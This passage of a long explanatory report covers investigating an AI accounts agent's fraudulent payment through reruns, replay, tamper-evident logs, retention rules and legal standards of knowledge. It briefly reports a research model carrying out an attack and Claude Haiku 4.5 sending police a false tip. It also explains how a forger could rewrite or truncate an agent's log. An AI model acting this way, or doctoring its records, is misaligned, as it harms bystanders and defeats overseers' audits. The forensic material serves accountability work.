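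Gruber and Hilgert ran into these problems with OpenClaw, which behaved differently from run to run even after they fixed every variable they could control. They attribute this to random sampling, differences in how the software assembled the context, and outside services whose responses depend on timing. In one example, a request for a reminder sometimes made the agent create a scheduled job and sometimes made it edit a file called HEARTBEAT.md. An investigator who had seen only the first behaviour in the laboratory might search a suspect's disk for a scheduled job, find none, and wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. What the model wrote and which tools it chose varied between runs, but the folders, settings files and credential stores, which ordinary code creates, stayed the same.

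### What providers and open software offer

A company that rents a closed model has few ways to make it repeatable, and some of them are disappearing. OpenAI has offered a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but promises only a "best effort". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint of the system that served the request, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs should "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which sells the same kind of service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. A developer reports in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the newer Responses interface has no seed and the older one marks it as deprecated.

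Temperature is also being phased out. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores customers' sampling settings. NeuralN3t (2026), a user of the coding program Cursor, got an error message that temperature was deprecated when using Opus 4.8 on Amazon's cloud. A log entry of "temperature 0" may therefore record a setting that never took effect, or even one that nobody sent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) found that the test software had logged a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although its requests had left the setting out.

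Companies that run open-weight models have better options, because the two best-known open programs for serving them, vLLM and SGLang, both have modes built on the Thinking Machines Lab approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials of the same prompt, while its deterministic mode produced one. Requests took about 34% longer on average in deterministic mode. It also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat outputs at temperatures above 0.

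These modes don't work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call an inference system deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler give bit-for-bit identical scores. They tested this while changing the batch size, how the software splits up a long prompt, and how much earlier work it reuses. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's special mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, every special mode they tried, in both programs, failed some comparisons of every kind. Their own system, Vosti, passed every comparison.

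One of their comparisons resembles what an investigator does. They had a model write a response token by token, then gave a fresh copy the prompt and the response so far in one block, and compared the scores for the next token. In vLLM's ordinary mode, only 53 of 384 pairs matched on Llama. An investigator who pastes the recovered 14:32 context into the model all at once will probably get slightly different scores from those of 3 March, even on the same machine. Most of these differences are too small to change which token the model picks.

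Speed remains the main reason not to use these modes all the time. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism cut the throughput of a batch of 11 simultaneous requests by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why deterministic inference has mostly stayed in debugging and verification. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast code and pads the batches so that the shape of the calculation stays the same, which gives 15–324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach.

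A company can't recover the original run by turning on a deterministic mode after the incident. The reruns would match one another, but they might not match the original, because the payment was made in ordinary mode, in a batch whose size nobody recorded. Fifty deterministic reruns with the same seed would also all give the same result, so an investigator who wants to know how often the agent pays has to vary the seed.

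### Replaying a run from its record

Recorded replay avoids the problem by not running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent program, ActiveGraph, that works this way, and other systems use variations on the procedure.

1. During the original run, save everything that could differ next time: each model response, tool result, clock reading and random number.
2. With each response, save a hash of the complete request that produced it. In ActiveGraph, the hash for a model call covers the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format.
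3. To replay, start the software again and give it the saved clock readings and random numbers.
4. Whenever it makes a request, hash the request and look for the same hash in the record.
5. If the hash is there, return the saved response.
6. If it isn't, the software has asked for something it did not ask for originally. Either stop and report the place, or make a live call and save everything from there on as a new branch.

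ActiveGraph has a strict replay mode, which stops at the first event that differs from the recording, and a permissive mode, which makes a new call and continues. The strict mode also catches mistakes in the recording. If code reads the computer's clock directly instead of using the saved time, a permissive replay may finish without an error, but a strict one fails at the event where the difference appears.

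Branching saves money because the replay takes everything before the branch from the record. If an investigator changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps require no new model calls.

When the question is what an agent knew, a replay may be most useful for rebuilding the agent's context. Many programs don't keep the text they send to the model, but the same version of the software will assemble that text again if it runs on the same inputs. If the hash of the rebuilt 14:32 request matches the one logged on 3 March, the investigator has the exact text. A mismatch means the text is wrong somewhere, but doesn't show where.

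Recorded replay can't show what the model would have done with any other input. Nakajima describes determinism only as a property of an existing log and does not claim that running the agent is reproducible.

### Four designs and what their authors measured

ActiveGraph builds the whole agent on its log. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recordings to test repairs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, September 2026) aims to preserve runs as evidence for auditors. Khatchadourian's protocol is for repeating and comparing runs of financial agents, and has no replay engine of its own.

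| Design | What comes from the record | At a mismatch | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveGraph (Nakajima) | Model and tool responses, found by hash | Stops or branches | Identical logs from repeated runs of a demonstration with 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls |
| Chronicle (Chawla and Koul) | Any chosen set of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, found by name and order | Stops if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than before | No differences in 20 replays of six incidents; 23 microseconds to record a step |
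| NovaFabric, September (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Model responses only | Tool calls go to the real environment, subject to safety limits | No live model call in 10 of 10 replays, but only 2 of 10 finished; about 76 KB per run |
| Financial-agent protocol (Khatchadourian) | Frozen tool responses, if the experimenter chooses to supply them | The experimenter sets a rule in advance | Decisions and tool sequences compared across 2,957 runs |

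The perfect scores for ActiveGraph and Chronicle show only that the record-keeping works on small examples. The ActiveGraph demonstration used prepared responses from the start, and Chronicle's six test agents used a simulated model.

NovaFabric's result of two out of ten is more informative because it shows what happens when a replay covers the model but not the tools. In the other eight cases, the software tried to contact real machines over the network and was still waiting when the time limit expired. With a payment tool, a careless replay might pay the invoice again. NovaFabric guards against this by classifying tools according to what they change and blocking the riskier ones unless the operator permits them.

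The program has since changed. In a second paper called *NovaFabric*, published in October, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes five modes with narrower promises.

- Forensic mode runs nothing and displays the record.
- Semantic mode scores the recorded responses by the similarity of their text.
- Exact mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for an exact repeat.
- Mocked mode reruns the software with saved responses, which now include results from some kinds of tools, and by default treats any mismatch as a failure.
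- Intervention mode, still experimental, replaces chosen responses with different ones.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the September test with the new tool replay. According to the October paper, running a decision again on a hosted model "is a new experiment, not a reproduction."

Chronicle tests whether a repaired tool would have prevented a recorded incident. In one of its six incidents, which is close to the accounts agent's, an attacker substitutes the account for a payout. Chronicle replays the model's recorded request to pay the wrong account but runs the payment tool live, with a new account check added. If the check blocks the payment, the repair works for this incident. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through.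 Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. Likewise, a recording of the €48,000 payment can test only the parts of the payment tool that this payment used.

Khatchadourian's protocol is a way to decide whether two runs are the same. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in the decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool for alerting a human. Another model called the same tools in the same order on three cases but reached different decisions.

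The 84% may be slightly too high because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer. The records don't show how often this happened.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest deciding beforehand which properties of a result matter to later steps, and treating two results as equivalent if they agree on those properties. For the accounts agent, the property is whether money goes to the account in the email. The wording of the payment note doesn't matter. An investigator studying what the agent knew would also record whether it queried the supplier table, because one run could query the table and another not, even if both end in payment.

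### Changing one item

A rerun can test what caused an outcome if the investigator changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) turns this into a general method. At each step *k*, the agent has a context *sₖ*, samples an action *aₖ* from the model's probabilities for that context, and receives a result *oₖ*. The run ends with an outcome *y* between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the agent pays the fraudster. The investigator changes something at step *k*, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the resulting distribution of outcomes with the original.

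Shah defines five kinds of change. In the accounts agent's case, an investigator could:

- Edit the context, for instance by restoring the 09:10 warning.
- Replace a tool's result, so that the 14:20 search returns the fraud notice.
- Force an action, such as querying the supplier table.
- Swap the model from that step onwards.
- Change nothing, and let the same model choose again.

Rerunning the agent from different steps, without changing the context it had at each one, helps to find where it committed to a decision. Suppose the company restarts the agent just before its 14:31 reasoning, and it pays in 41 of 50 runs. If the company restarts it just after that reasoning, with "Pay today" already in the context, it pays in all 50. The agent had already decided to pay when it sent the payment request at 14:32.

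Restarting at 14:20, before the search, might give 40 payments out of 50. That restart also makes the agent redo its 14:31 reasoning, so the ten runs without a payment can't be attributed to the search. Shah's rule is to take the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which here is the reasoning at 14:31.

This doesn't work when a failure requires two steps to go wrong together. For example, the agent might pay only if the 13:00 summary drops the warning and the agent also skips the supplier table. Shah's test case has this form, and its figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. If both steps stay as they were, the bad outcome is certain. Redoing either one alone cuts the probability to 30%, so each seems responsible for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total. But redoing both cuts it to 9%, a drop of only 91 points.

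The remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It adds the steps in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Keeping one bad step raises the risk from 9% to 30%, and keeping the other as well raises it to 100%. Each step adds 21 points when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, for an average of 45.5. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45.

Those tests used artificial cases with known answers, which is a sensible place to begin, but real sessions are much messier. The method also requires stand-ins for any tools with real effects. Shah accepts this extra work because the easier alternative performs badly. On an existing benchmark, language models that read a transcript and named the step at fault were right only about 14% of the time.

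### Fifty runs without the warning and fifty with it

To test the warning, the company rebuilds the context as it stood before the 14:31 reasoning and makes a second copy with the 09:10 warning restored. Both copies keep the date of 3 March. The company replaces the payment tool with a dummy and the other tools with saved responses. Khatchadourian points out that saved responses aren't enough if the agent asks a new question, so the company also needs a rule for new questions. For example, it could answer queries to the supplier table from a copy of the table as it stood at 14:32. The company then runs each version 50 times, with these invented results.

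| Context | Payments | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recovered, without the warning | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| With the warning restored | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2–16% |

The difference is 76 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 85. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size.

The difference could still come from adding text, whatever it says, because any added text changes the model's calculations and a longer context can make it reason differently. The company should run a third version with an unrelated email of the same length in the same place. If the agent pays in about 40 of those 50 runs, the content of the warning caused the difference.

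The company should also test the warning in the form the agent would have seen if the summariser had worked properly. That would be one line in the middle of a summary, which is a weaker reminder than the full email placed just before the invoice.

### Twenty runs without a payment

Suppose instead that the company reruns the recovered context 20 times and the agent never pays. Someone will probably say that the agent could not have made the payment unless somebody had tampered with it. Twenty runs are far too few for that conclusion. If the true rate of payment is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, set this equal to 5%:

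(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, the agent could still pay in up to about 14% of such cases. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a payment. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the limit.

Even if the agent made the payment in only 1% of reruns, the original payment would not be surprising. An agent that handles thousands of invoices will sometimes do things that have a 1% chance of happening, and the company is investigating this payment because the money disappeared, not because it chose the payment at random. A very low rate in the reruns is a good reason to check the rebuilt context for gaps, but it does not prove that there are any.

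Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence too. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that reaches one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time, so the same agent can look more consistent when it is tested fewer times.

### From a tendency to one payment

The hundred reruns show that the warning would have made payment much less likely. They also come close to showing that its absence caused the payment of 3 March. If 100 moments like 14:31 each had one definite outcome with the warning and one without it, then at the measured rates the agent would pay in 82 of them without the warning and in 6 with it. Even if the agent would have paid in all 6 either way, the other 76 payments would have happened only because the warning was missing. So the probability that the warning would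 have stopped a given payment is at least 76/82, or about 93%. With the less favourable ends of the two intervals, 69% and 16%, this minimum falls to about 77%.

That is strong evidence, but no number of further reruns could show that the payment of 3 March was not one of the six. More runs would only narrow the intervals around 82% and 6%. The imagined pairs of outcomes are also questionable, because if the software chose "pay" by a random draw, there may be no fact about what the same draw would have produced in a different context. Fixing the seed does not entirely solve this, because once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

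The calculation also depends on how faithfully the reruns reproduce the original conditions. They use the model that is available now and the context that the investigator managed to rebuild. If the rebuilt instruction file is missing a paragraph, the 82% rate applies to an agent with different instructions from the one that made the decision. Gruber and Hilgert add that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation for what an agent did.

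Reruns can also correct a misleading impression from a single run. In the original run, Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it realised the internet was real. Reruns showed that stopping was the unusual result, which nobody would have had reason to suspect from the original transcript alone.

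## Keeping records complete, unaltered and available

No single organisation has all the records an investigator needs to rebuild the 14:32 context or rerun the payment. Some are on a computer in the finance department, and others are with the model supplier, the mail host and the bank. Each organisation deletes data on its own schedule, and more than one could be blamed for the missing €48,000.

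### Who holds what

| Holder | Records that others may lack | What an investigator can't establish without them |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Transcripts and memory files of an agent that runs locally, and what the user saw and approved | Whether a person approved the payment |
| Deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) | Instructions, assembled requests, permissions, document index, supplier table | What the agent received and what else it could have found |
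| Model provider | Full reasoning, exact model version, requests as they arrived | What the model wrote before it paid, and whether the deployer's copy of the request is accurate |
| Tool operator, such as the bank or mail host | What the tool received and returned, and when | Whether the agent's record of its actions is accurate |

One missing record can make an investigation fail even when everyone cooperates. For example, the 14:31 reasoning is lost if the provider has kept no copy and the deployer discards its encrypted copy because it can't read it.

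Ezell and colleagues note that a log of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. They recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. A provider can do this if the agent uses the provider's own browser, as OpenAI's Operator did. If the agent uses a person's browser, the developer may have to ask that person for the details.

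A provider also has little incentive to hand over evidence that its model was at fault. As soon as the deployer discovers the loss, it should send the provider the identifiers of the relevant requests and ask in writing that everything connected with them be kept.

### Thirty days, or nothing

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI generally kept inputs and outputs from its developer service for up to 30 days. Both companies offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider normally stores nothing. These terms change over time and differ between products, so an investigator needs the contract that was in force on the day the agent made its decision.

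For the payment of 3 March, these periods would give the following dates.

| Record | Kept for | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime logs on the computer, if the agent ran on OpenClaw | 24 hours | 4 March |
| Provider's copy, by default | 30 days | 2 April |
| Provider's copy, after a detected policy breach | Up to two years | March 2028 |
| Provider's copy, under zero data retention | Not kept | None |

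The two-year period would probably not help, because a payment to a fraudster who has deceived the agent looks like any other payment.

Incidents can take much longer than thirty days to surface. If nobody at the company had noticed the fraud, the supplier would eventually have asked for its money, but many suppliers wait to ask until an invoice is a month or two late. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Lawsuits can come much later, since a party in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

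A zero data retention agreement binds only the provider, so the deployer can still save everything it sends and receives. It has more reason to do so, because nobody else will have a copy. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may prevent a full investigation. They suggest that providers restrict who can have such an agreement, which could at least reduce some kinds of misuse.

### A hash chain in three entries

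A surviving record may have been altered. Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that a log anyone can edit is not evidence, because without cryptographic protection nobody can tell a doctored record from a genuine one. A common protection is the hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the previous one.

1. When something happens, the software writes a record *rᵢ*.
2. It joins the record to the previous entry's hash and computes a new hash, *hᵢ* = H(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*). The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
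3. It stores the new hash with the record.
4. To check the log later, an investigator recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is too long to work out by hand, but a toy version is enough to show the mechanism. Each record is written as a number, and its hash is the remainder when that number plus seven times the previous hash is divided by 997.

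| Entry | Record | As a number | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:20, search returned 10 results | 142010 | 142010 + 7 × 0 = 142010 | 436 |
| 2 | 14:30, agent fetched 1 email | 143001 | 143001 + 7 × 436 = 146053 | 491 |
| 3 | 14:32, agent paid €48 thousand | 143248 | 143248 + 7 × 491 = 146685 | 126 |

Someone at the company might want to change "10 results" to "20 results" so that the agent would appear to have received the fraud notice, which ranked 14th, and ignored it. The first record would then be 142020, which gives a hash of 446, but the log has 436. If the forger corrects that hash, the second entry should have a hash of 561, but the log has 491. If the forger corrects that as well, the third should have 616, but the log has 126.

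With the toy function, it is easy to change a record without detection, because adding 997 to any record leaves its hash unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What a valid chain does not prove

A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every hash to the end so that the chain passes the check. The investigator will detect this only if someone else kept the original final hash, 126.

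The chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if the entry was false. If a faulty search tool reported ten results when it had returned none, the chain preserves that mistake.

An event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain, so checking the chain won't reveal that it's missing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, lets the agent continue by default when the recorder fails. This prevents a logging fault from stopping a company's work, but it also allows the agent to act without leaving a record. For payments, a company could instead block the payment tool from running until the log entry is safely stored.

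The chain doesn't show whether someone cut off the end. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 491, with no sign that a payment followed.

Outside timestamps help reveal deletion and rewriting. The company sends only its latest hash, not the log, to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time and returns the result. If the company has the hash 126 stamped at 14:35, any later version of the log must still produce 126 at the third entry. EU law presumes that a "qualified" timestamp, one from an approved supplier, gives the right time and that the stamped data is unchanged. But the stamp shows only that the entry existed by 14:35, so it can't rule out a false entry written at 14:34.

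The company could also hide an inconvenient timestamp, so it is safer to send each hash to a second party, such as an auditor or insurer, as soon as it is made. If the second party receives a hash every hour, the company can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records. Regular entries that record only that the logger is running would make it easier to notice that the logger has failed or that the end of the log is missing.

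To find events that nobody logged, an investigator needs records made independently of the agent. A payment on the bank's list with no matching log entry proves that the log is incomplete. The provider's bill can show the same thing if it charges for more tokens than the log accounts for.

NovaFabric combines a signature, an outside timestamp and an append-only log, which allows additions but no changes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili treats these as separate proofs, so NovaFabric's checker can report that a record is intact but not trusted, for instance when the signer's identity is uncertain. NovaFabric also treats the record's files as untrusted once the agent has run, because an agent that can write files could plant a link in its own record that leads to something else. It removes such links and notes the removal.

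### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has three provisions on logs, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. FireTail, which sells AI security software, argues in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) that scheduled exports and manually triggered captures would not count as automatic.

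The Act defines the events by their purpose. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

More specific fields apply only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. They include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly applies similar fields to every high-risk system.

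Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* limits this duty to logs under the provider's control. Article 26(6) puts a matching duty on the deployer. The provider is whoever supplies the finished system, which could be a software firm that rents its model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory's own copy of the reasoning may therefore fall outside both duties.

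None of these provisions applies yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services
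- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had been published by then.

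An agent that pays supplier invoices does not appear to be high-risk, because Annex III does not list that use. The company could therefore comply with the Act without keeping any logs of the payment.

### Whether the EU minimum would answer items A to D

Even if the accounts agent did count as high-risk, the Act would leave its provider a lot of freedom over what to log. *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could plausibly argue that it is enough to log the time of each model and tool call, the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, and any alerts or version changes.

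| Item | What such a log would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Supplier's email | The mail tool ran at 14:30 | The email's text and the sender's address |
| B. Morning's warning | The mail tool ran at 09:10, and the software made a summary at 13:00 | What the warning said and whether the summary kept it |
| C. Fraud notice | A document search ran at 14:20 | The query, the ten results and the notice's rank |
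| D. Old account number | No call to the supplier table | Any query made by a script or a sub-agent outside the log |

The investigator gets a useful answer only for D, because the relevant fact there is that a call did not happen. For the other three, they would know when to look but would have nothing to read.

Article 12 can also be read more strictly. It requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and for a system that sends money, this could reasonably include the account it paid and the document that supplied the account number. But the risks that logs are meant to reveal under the Act are mainly risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's loss of €48,000 does not fit that description very well. Until a standard on logging or a court decision settles the question, a company that wants to explain its agent's payments should record the complete requests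 and not rely on the legal minimum.

### Losing evidence in the United States

US federal law has no general rule about what an AI agent must log. Its main requirement is that a party preserve the relevant evidence it already has once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The finance director's questions on 5 March suggest that the company could expect a dispute before a lawyer's letter arrived. It should have suspended automatic deletion and contacted its providers that day.

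Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a party loses electronic information. The court works through these questions.

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can anyone restore or replace the information from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
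5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment.

If the company let the 14:32 request expire on 2 April but the provider had a copy, the inquiry would end at the third question. If no copy existed, the supplier could ask to present evidence about the loss and perhaps to recover some of its costs. Even gross carelessness would not be enough for the harshest sanctions. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

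The rule deals with information that a party lost, so a company that never saved its agent's requests has a good argument that it lost nothing. This rewards companies for logging less. Courts can limit the advantage, as one did in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007). The defendants' website held data about its users' requests only briefly in working memory. The court ordered them to start preserving it, but did not punish them for failing to keep it earlier. An agent's assembled request can exist in working memory similarly, so a court could presumably order a company to save future requests, though that would not recover earlier ones such as the request from 3 March.

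### The order that OpenAI keep its chat logs

The most far-reaching preservation order for AI records so far came in a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. It affected most ChatGPT users and API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers or developers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

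The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the preservation order, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats had ended on 26 September. It still had to preserve the data it had already set aside and keep saving logs for certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

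For a few months, OpenAI kept records that it would normally have deleted after 30 days. They would have been little use to a company investigating its own agent, because OpenAI had stored them separately for one lawsuit and allowed only a small legal and security team to access them. The order also meant that OpenAI kept private conversations that users had deleted, for a lawsuit that didn't involve those users.

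### Getting a log into evidence

A party that offers a log as evidence has to persuade the court that the log is what the party says it is. In US federal courts this is usually easy. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. For a machine's output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party meet this requirement by describing the process that produced the output and showing that the process gives accurate results. Under Rules 902(13) and 902(14), a qualified person can often certify a machine record or a copy of electronic data in writing instead of testifying. The certificate for a copy typically relies on the copy's hash matching the original's.

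A log can pass these tests and still be incomplete or wrong. The other side can tell the jury that the company could have edited its files, which makes outside timestamps or a second party's copy valuable. Text that people wrote, such as the supplier's email, may also raise hearsay questions if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true, because the hearsay rule restricts using out-of-court statements for that purpose. The rule is less of an obstacle when the party wants to prove only that the agent received the email.

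Proposed Rule 707 would add a reliability test for AI output that a party offers without an expert, when the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the standards for experts in Rule 702, including sufficient data and reliable methods. After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend action yet. It revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side.

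Proposed Rule 707 has made little progress since. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. The committee planned a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule, if it survives, could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

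Rule 707 would probably not apply to the log of the 14:32 request, because the log records what the software sent and contains no opinion. The rule could well apply if the company asked a language model to read the log and then presented the model's conclusion that the agent never had the warning. The unsupported answers that Yun and colleagues got from models doing similar work are a good reason for such a test. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

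The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fakes, to hold in reserve. To force an inquiry into whether a log was fabricated, a party would first need enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee saw no urgent need for the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

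### The case against keeping everything

An agent's complete log can be more intrusive than the email archive it draws on. It may include staff members' messages, customers' personal details and passwords that a tool returned by mistake, all in one searchable place. An attacker who stole the accounts agent's log would learn how the company pays its suppliers and which warnings its agent tends to miss. Anyone who sued the company and obtained a court order for the log could also read it.

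EU data protection law requires the company to collect no more personal data than its purpose calls for and to delete the data when it no longer needs it. People can also ask the company to erase data about them, although it may keep what it needs to bring or defend legal claims. That exception covers the records of a disputed payment much more clearly than it covers every email the agent has read, kept in case one of them matters later.

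Cost is a weaker objection, provided the company stores the log sensibly. An agent resends its history with each call, so saving every request in full means saving the same text over and over. Take a session of 300 calls that grows evenly to 41,200 tokens, or roughly 165 kilobytes of text. Each call adds about 550 bytes, and the full requests come to

550 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) ≈ 25 megabytes

Saving only the additions takes 165 kilobytes, about 150 times less. The software must then also record everything it removes from the context.

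Redaction partly addresses the privacy objection. The company can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "supplier 17", so that an analyst can follow one supplier through the log without learning who it is. But automatic redaction tends to remove email addresses, and in this case the sender's address is the main evidence of fraud. The company therefore needs to store the unredacted original more securely.

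Sealed storage, an encrypted version of the separate content store that OpenTelemetry recommends, can provide that. Only a few people can open it, preferably two at a time and with a record of each opening. Encryption also removes a conflict between hash chains and the right to erasure. Deleting a record from an ordinary chain makes the check fail at that point. If the chain covers the encrypted text and each person's data has its own key, the company can erase a person's data by destroying their key, which leaves the chain intact. Nobody can then read the entry, but an investigator can still confirm that it was there. This works only if no copy of the key or the unencrypted text survives elsewhere.

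The sealed text needs a retention period. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They would make the initial period longer when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's accounts, or handles information about weapons. Developers could then delete the logs of most of an agent's work on the ordinary schedule.

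For the accounts agent, the company might keep ordinary sessions for 90 days and sessions with a payment above €10,000 for six years. The longer period has to cover the whole session, not just the payment call. The agent read the fraud warning at 09:10 in an ordinary email, when no payment was in progress. If only high-risk actions were kept for six years, the record of that email would have been deleted after 90 days.

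## Legal standards of knowledge and how an agent's record meets them

The law has several definitions of knowing, so a complete record of the payment would not settle a legal dispute about it. The company's insurer might refuse to cover a payment that the company knew was fraudulent, while the supplier's lawyer might need to show only that the company should have checked. The 14:32 request could help the company in a dispute with the insurer but hurt it in one with the supplier.

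Nobody can sue or prosecute the accounts agent, because the law treats it as property. What it knew still matters, because the law may count its knowledge as the company's, and its log may show what its builders could have foreseen. The standards below are American, and other legal systems define some of them differently.

### Four levels of fault

The *Model Penal Code* is a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly adopted. It defines four levels of fault. A court applies them separately to each fact that an offence requires, so an investigator has to identify the fact before asking who knew it. For the payment, the fact is that the new account did not belong to the supplier.

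| Level | What it requires | A human clerk who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result, and being aware of the fact or believing or hoping it is true | Pays the fraudster in return for a share |
| Knowledge | Being aware of the fact | Knows the account is a fraudster's and pays to clear the backlog |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Thinks "this could be a scam" and pays without checking |
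| Negligence | Failing to perceive such a risk, in a gross departure from reasonable care | Never thinks of fraud, although the sender's address is wrong |

A person who meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. If an offence doesn't specify a level, the prosecutor has to prove at least recklessness.

The first three levels depend on what went on in the clerk's mind. Negligence doesn't, but the Code still judges the clerk by "the circumstances known to him". So even a court deciding only whether the payment was careless must first establish what was in the agent's context.

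Under the Code, a person also knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. A clerk who thinks the account is very probably a fraudster's therefore knows it in the legal sense. The exception makes statements of belief useful to a defendant. If the agent had written "this looks like a test invoice" before paying, the company's lawyers could offer that line as evidence of an actual belief that there was no fraud.

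### Choosing not to find out

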